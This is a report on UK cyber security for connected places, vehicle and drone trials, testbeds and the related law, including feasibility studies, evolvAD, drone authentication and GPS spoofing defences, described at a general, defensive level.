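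Large organisations usually had a security team, so people who designed or used the technology thought of security as "someone else's job". Small organisations often had no one working on security. Thinks Insight & Strategy found no guidance on connected places specific to any of these sectors, so managers had to combine general advice on connected places with general security advice for their industry.

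The interviewees didn't think connected places technology posed a different kind of threat from their other IT, and saw no need to manage it differently. They disagreed with DSIT on this, whose whole programme assumes that connected places need particular care. The interviewees are right that passwords, updates and contracts matter everywhere, but an office system rarely controls anything that can injure a passer-by, and some of them worried about such injuries. One person in rail imagined an attacker who could "put every signal on green". Railways have interlocking systems to prevent this, so the remark is better evidence of anxiety than of a likely attack.

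None of this research measures whether the guidance has made incidents rarer or milder. The survey counts precautions, the trial with six councils improved a set of documents, and the interviews record opinions. Counting incidents before and after the guidance would not show this reliably, because a council that improves its monitoring will find attacks it used to miss. Hours of lost service would be a fairer measure. The UK government had no proven foreign model to copy, since its *Secure connected places international evidence project* found "no standout best practice at present".

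### What the law requires

The Principles and the Playbook are only advice. The NCSC places most stress on the legal duties covering personal data, under the GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. It also tells authorities to consider health and safety law and the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on operators of essential services. Those regulations apply only above certain size thresholds, and an ordinary council's traffic signals probably fall below them.

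A bill now before Parliament would regulate more of the suppliers. Shelby (2026) explains in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the government introduced it in November 2025 to extend regulation to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. They would have to report serious incidents in two stages, within 24 and 72 hours. It is less clear whether the bill would add duties for councils.

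Ministers were still changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill this autumn. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that they were considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. If the ban covered council contracts, authorities would no longer make the judgement about foreign influence that the Principles now leave to them. The bill had finished its committee stage in the House of Lords by mid-September, but it was not yet law on 19 October, the date of a further government amendment described in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Even after the bill becomes law, many of the changes will need secondary legislation before they take effect, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Until then, a council that wants its signals contractor to report an attack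 within a day has to put that in the contract.

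## Vehicle and drone trials, and the testbeds

The best evidence that a self-driving car is secure comes from engineers who attack it and record what happens. The Catapult has joined several vehicle trials and a drone project devoted to security, but in the vehicle trial with the clearest public record, another organisation did the security work.

### Attacking a car on purpose

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the brakes, steering and locks, and exchange messages over an internal network. On the most common type of network, a computer generally acts on a message without checking who sent it. Testers connect to the network, record the normal traffic, then send forged or garbled messages and see whether the brakes respond. They also look for ways to reach the network from outside the car. In 2015 two American researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek,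 reached a Jeep Cherokee's internal network through the mobile connection of its entertainment system, and could interfere with the brakes and transmission from miles away. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A connected car may communicate over the mobile network, short-range radio or both. Testers imitate a phone mast, replay old messages and forge new ones, such as a warning of a crash that hasn't happened. They try the roadside cabinet's physical ports, default passwords and the contractor's maintenance login. They also test the servers the equipment connects to, because an attacker who controls those may be able to reach every junction at once.

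Satellite positioning can be attacked in two ways. Jamming covers the weak satellite signals with noise, so the car loses its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the car calculates a false position without detecting the error. Testers need a shielded room or special permission to try either attack, because broadcasting these signals on a public road is normally illegal and would affect everyone else nearby.

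A single successful attack in a test proves that a weakness exists. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the defence withstood the attacks the testers tried, on that version of the software and in those conditions. The system may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has thought of, and the next update may introduce a new weakness.

### The seven studies of 2020

In August 2019 CCAV, Zenzic and Innovate UK opened a competition to define a British facility for this kind of testing. Innovate UK's *Connected and autonomous vehicle cyber-security feasibility studies* requires every project to find ways to measure and maintain resilience, specify a test facility, and explore the commercial opportunities. The commercial reports were to stay confidential. The rules excluded security testing, except to demonstrate a new technique, so the studies mostly covered how to test vehicles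 rather than how well any vehicle performed.

The organisers planned to spend up to £2 million on at most five projects. They instead funded seven smaller ones for £1.2 million in total, according to Zenzic's *Winners of £1.2 million self-driving vehicle cyber security feasibility studies funding announced* (2020). All had to finish by 31 March 2020.

| Project | Partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|
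| BeARCAT | Cisco, Millbrook Proving Ground, Telefonica UK (O2), University of Warwick | Testing connected vehicle networks at existing testbeds |
| ResiCAV | HORIBA MIRA, BT, CFMS Services, Oxfordshire County Council, Techworks, Thales, University of Warwick | Spotting and answering attacks in real time |
| PNT Cyber Resilience | Spirent, University of Warwick | Attacks on positioning, navigation and timing |
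| CAVShield | Honda R&D Europe (UK), IBM, Nexor, Toshiba, University of Bristol | Data privacy and weaknesses across large fleets |
| Project Meili | IDIADA UK, Crypta Labs, Teskalabs | A platform for testing the risks of greater connectivity |
| V2X Vulnerability Mapping | F-Secure | Affordable tests for roadside and vehicle communications |
| DT-4-CT | Chilton Computing, Huduma, Oxfordshire County Council, Science and Technology Facilities Council | Testing with a digital twin |

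The Catapult is not a partner in any of these projects, although the rules let research organisations join business-led projects. Its only visible link is a footnote to a 2017 forecast by the Transport Systems Catapult. Virgin Media O2 uses that forecast in describing O2's work on BeARCAT, valuing the UK market for connected and autonomous vehicles at £28 billion in 2035. In Zenzic's announcement, a minister valued the sector at £62 billion by 2030, so the two forecasts presumably counted different things.

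There is no documented case of the Catapult itself testing a vehicle's security. For comparison, the University of Warwick's *Cyber security of Connected Autonomous Vehicles trialled* describes real-world tests of four inventions for connecting vehicles to each other and to roadside equipment more securely and privately.

### What the studies found

BeARCAT's main technical report, *Connected Vehicle & Infrastructure Security Assessment* (2020), assumes that no computer system can be completely secure, so the aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Its method is to map the vehicle and everything it communicates with, identify the attack surface, rank the threats, choose tests and fix what fails, then repeat the process as software and threats change. Much of this would have to be automated because there is so much to test. The partners thought researchers were already studying the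 car's internal systems extensively, and wanted mobile networks and cloud servers to get equal attention.

According to the report, manufacturers settle a vehicle's physical components two to three years before production starts, and may be responsible for its security for a working life of 10 to 15 years. A component could therefore still be in use 18 years after an engineer chose it. Its defences start to become outdated before the car is sold, so a successful trial at launch provides little evidence about the vehicle's security in later years.

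BeARCAT also considered where a test facility should go. Kernohan, a commercial manager at Millbrook, writes that the overheads of running one are so high that it should be within an existing test site. Millbrook is such a site, with 70 km of track and its own mobile network.

The ResiCAV project studied how vehicles and roads could detect, understand and respond to attacks as they happen. HORIBA MIRA's *Ground-breaking ResiCAV Project Highlights ‘Urgent Need’ for UK Road Transport Cybersecurity Programme* proposes a national centre of excellence called CYB-R and states that the consortium's next step is to find funding for it.

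The satellite positioning study, which included field trials, concluded that jamming and spoofing can cause a severe loss of function and safety in these vehicles, according to the University of Warwick's *The future of cyber-security in connected and autonomous mobility analysed by WMG*. The team wanted independent facilities that could run such attacks in a laboratory and in live conditions. It also recommended a shielded chamber large enough to drive a car into, which Warwick already had.

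All three studies recommended spending on the kind of facilities that their partners owned or hoped to build. A three-month study by interested parties is weak evidence of how urgently these were needed, though the recommendations may well be right, because the people who know how to test vehicles mostly work at test sites.

### What became of the centre of excellence

The seven projects jointly recommended a Cyber Centre of Excellence. In Zenzic's *Cyber Resilience in Connected and Automated Mobility (CAM)*, Mark Cracknell, Zenzic's head of technology, describes a hub that would link existing facilities, monitor the security of vehicles in use and combine the projects' methods into one framework. According to Kernohan, such a centre was to support vehicle approvals from 2024 under Zenzic's earlier roadmap.

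The follow-up that Zenzic describes was a smaller project with Thales and the testbeds. It aimed to build a proof of concept for how vehicles could detect and report new threats in real time. The results included prototype software and a legal report on the braking system. The report outlines how a company might argue, for each vehicle, that it had made the brakes' vulnerability "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual test in British safety law. Such an argument could matter in court after a crash. It is unclear whether anyone ever set up the centre.

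### evolvAD and earlier vehicle trials

The Catapult says it has been involved in 20 programmes on connected and autonomous vehicles. The partners' roles are clearest in evolvAD, a 21-month project in which Nissan tested self-driving cars on residential streets and country lanes. The cars were tested in simulators and on private tracks before they went on public roads. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the government and the partners shared the cost.

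Connected Places Catapult (2025) describes its role as using AI to make detailed maps from aerial images. SBD Automotive, a consultancy, handled on-board cyber security and the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to use. Nissan had described the same division of work in its launch release, carried by Automotive World. An altered map could mislead a car that relies on it, but the Catapult presents its tool as a cheaper way to make maps, not as protection against tampering.

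evolvAD won a project of the year award in October 2025 for the way its cars coped with speed bumps, mini-roundabouts, oncoming traffic and blind bends. This is evidence of driving ability, and a car can drive beautifully and still accept a forged command. When the tests ended, Autocar's *Nissan finishes testing autonomous Leafs on UK roads* reported that full results would follow soon. The award announcement contains nothing on what SBD Automotive tested or found.

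The Catapult's summary gives three earlier projects a line or less each and mentions no security results for them, though it is too short to rule out security work by one of the partners. According to the Catapult, HumanDrive made the longest and most complex journey by an autonomous vehicle on UK roads. ServCity studied how cities could accommodate autonomous vehicles, and FLOURISH, in Bristol, looked at how they could help an ageing population.

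### Angoka and the identity of drones

The Catapult's drone work involved security technology more directly. In January 2021 the Belfast security firm Angoka announced the Unmanned Aircraft Systems Authentication System, a project it led with Cranfield University and the Catapult (ANGOKA, 2021). The Future Flight Challenge, a public research programme, funded the project. Angoka's executive chairman also sits on the government's Advisory Group.

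Drones can broadcast an identity and position so that air traffic systems and other aircraft can locate them. If the broadcast is unprotected, an attacker can pose as somebody else's drone or invent one. To give each drone an electronic identity that is hard to copy or alter, the partners adapted a device that Angoka had developed for cars. A traffic management system could then check that a message came from the drone it named.

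Connected Places Catapult's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Authentication System (UASAS) project* has three stages: a prototype device, a prototype system linked to drone traffic management, and a field trial. The trial, held at Cranfield one January, included a drone flight and a real-time demonstration, and showed that the parts could work together in the air. The Catapult's project page doesn't mention any attempt by outsiders to break the system, which would be a stronger test than a demonstration by its developers.

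Authentication also can't detect a rogue drone that stays silent. Radar or a camera has to find the drone before anyone can notice that it has no valid identity. The Catapult says the system will help alert airports and power grids to rogue drones, but the project's publicity doesn't mention this limit. A genuine drone with a spoofed satellite receiver can also send a false position that passes authentication, like the bus with a faulty computer.

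The Catapult's task in the project is unclear. Connected Places Catapult's *The Unmanned Aircraft Systems Authentication System consortium announced* quotes its chief technology officer on building confidence in drones and supporting a valuable market, but assigns the Catapult no technical component. Angoka has continued with the technology. The European Space Agency's *Secure 5G-SatCom for UAVs* describes a later agency project that fits Angoka's "Ranger" device to a drone to secure a control link that switches to satellite when 5G coverage fails.

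### Helix Geospace and false satellite signals

In 2020, Helix Geospace, which makes very small antennas, joined an accelerator that the Catapult ran with Wayra UK, part of the telecoms company Telefonica. Its chief technology officer, Oliver Leisten, told the Catapult that the firm was developing protection against spoofing. The receiver measures the direction a signal comes from and compares it with the known position of the satellite that supposedly sent it.

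A common way to measure direction is to compare a signal's arrival at two or more antennas, though Helix's design may differ. The main civilian GPS signal has a wavelength of about 19 cm. Suppose a car faces north with two antennas side by side on its roof, 9.5 cm apart:

- A satellite due east, 60 degrees above the horizon, is slightly closer to the right-hand antenna. The difference is 9.5 × cos 60°, or about 4.8 cm, which the receiver detects as a shift of a quarter of a wavelength.
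- A satellite due west, 30 degrees up, is closer to the left-hand antenna by 9.5 × cos 30°, or about 8.2 cm.
- An attacker in a van straight ahead broadcasts imitations of both. Each reaches the two antennas at the same moment, so the difference is zero when it should be 4.8 cm or 8.2 cm, and the receiver can reject them.

With only two antennas, a receiver can't distinguish between signals from straight ahead and directly overhead, so a practical system needs at least a third antenna, out of line with the other two. The receiver calculates each satellite's expected direction from the time, the satellite's published orbit and the receiver's own rough location. A rough location is enough because GPS satellites are about 20,000 km up, so an error of 1 km changes the expected direction by less than a hundredth of a degree. The system also needs the car's heading, and must get the time and orbits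 from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

The method works well against a single transmitter, because signals from one van all arrive from the same direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky. Tall buildings make it harder because they reflect genuine signals, which then arrive from the wrong direction, and a receiver that is too strict will reject them. An attacker with several transmitters, perhaps on drones, could imitate several directions. Jamming is a separate problem, since knowing where the noise comes from doesn't restore the car's position.

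Leisten credits the Catapult with leadership in the market and with letting companies exchange ideas. Helix got technical help from a separate centre, the Satellite Applications Catapult, which gave it access to an antenna test range in Oxfordshire. Connected Places Catapult's profile of Helix describes the protection as under development and includes no test results.

### Security in the Catapult's grant programmes

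The Catapult also runs small grants for the Department for Transport. Connected Places Catapult's *Winners announced for the inaugural Security Technology Research and Innovation Grants* covers a 2020/21 round of 18 projects, each worth up to £30,000. The round mostly funded work on physical security. UKAuthority's *Government launches S-TRIG programme for security research* lists the five areas as aviation, borders, prison contraband, crowded places and infrastructure, and defence against drones. The winners' work included X-ray scanning, explosives and nets for catching drones, and no project title mentions cyber security.

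The Catapult has run the larger programme, Transport Research and Innovation Grants, since 2019, according to its *£1.95m will fund 51 projects to improve the UK’s transport system*. The Department for Transport's *Transport Research Innovation Grant (TRIG)* (2024) lists winners from 2019 to 2023. The closest to cyber security is a 2021 project by the firm RazorSecure, which set out to demonstrate a secure way for maintenance staff to work on the digital systems of old and new trains.

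Cyber security is more prominent in the current round. Connected Places Catapult's *TRIG 2026 Competition Guidance* (2026) asks for ideas to protect automated freight from hacking, including hacking with AI, and lists cyber security among the "critical technologies" that the department wants to bring into transport. Grants are worth up to £45,000, and winners should hear in January 2027. The freight category has room for only five projects, and security is one of seven questions they could address. Projects will last about five months and can go no further than testing in a relevant environment, so even a successful one will be far from ready for the road.

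### The rules for vehicles

The government's first rules for vehicle security were eight voluntary principles from 2017. Under these, company boards should take responsibility for security, and manufacturers should manage risks from suppliers and look after products once they are on the road. Systems should have several layers of defence and secure software and data, and should respond sensibly when their defences or sensors fail. Like the NCSC's later Principles, the 2017 principles contain few measurable requirements.

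The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is binding, but it mainly concerns safe driving. It allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human in control, and it makes a named company responsible for how the vehicle drives. A car that an attacker could easily take over would presumably not qualify. Much of the detail still depends on secondary legislation. The Catapult says its experts "helped inform" the Act, but it doesn't identify a provision they influenced, and the topics it has named in connection with the Act don't include security.

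The most specific security requirements are in two United Nations regulations. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cyber security throughout a vehicle's life, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. The European Union made both compulsory for all new cars in July 2024, and its vehicle approval rules also apply in Northern Ireland. Great Britain has its own approval scheme and did not adopt that deadline, but a manufacturer that sells the same model across Europe must still comply. Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to monitor for new attacks after the car is on sale, which a trial of a few months cannot do.
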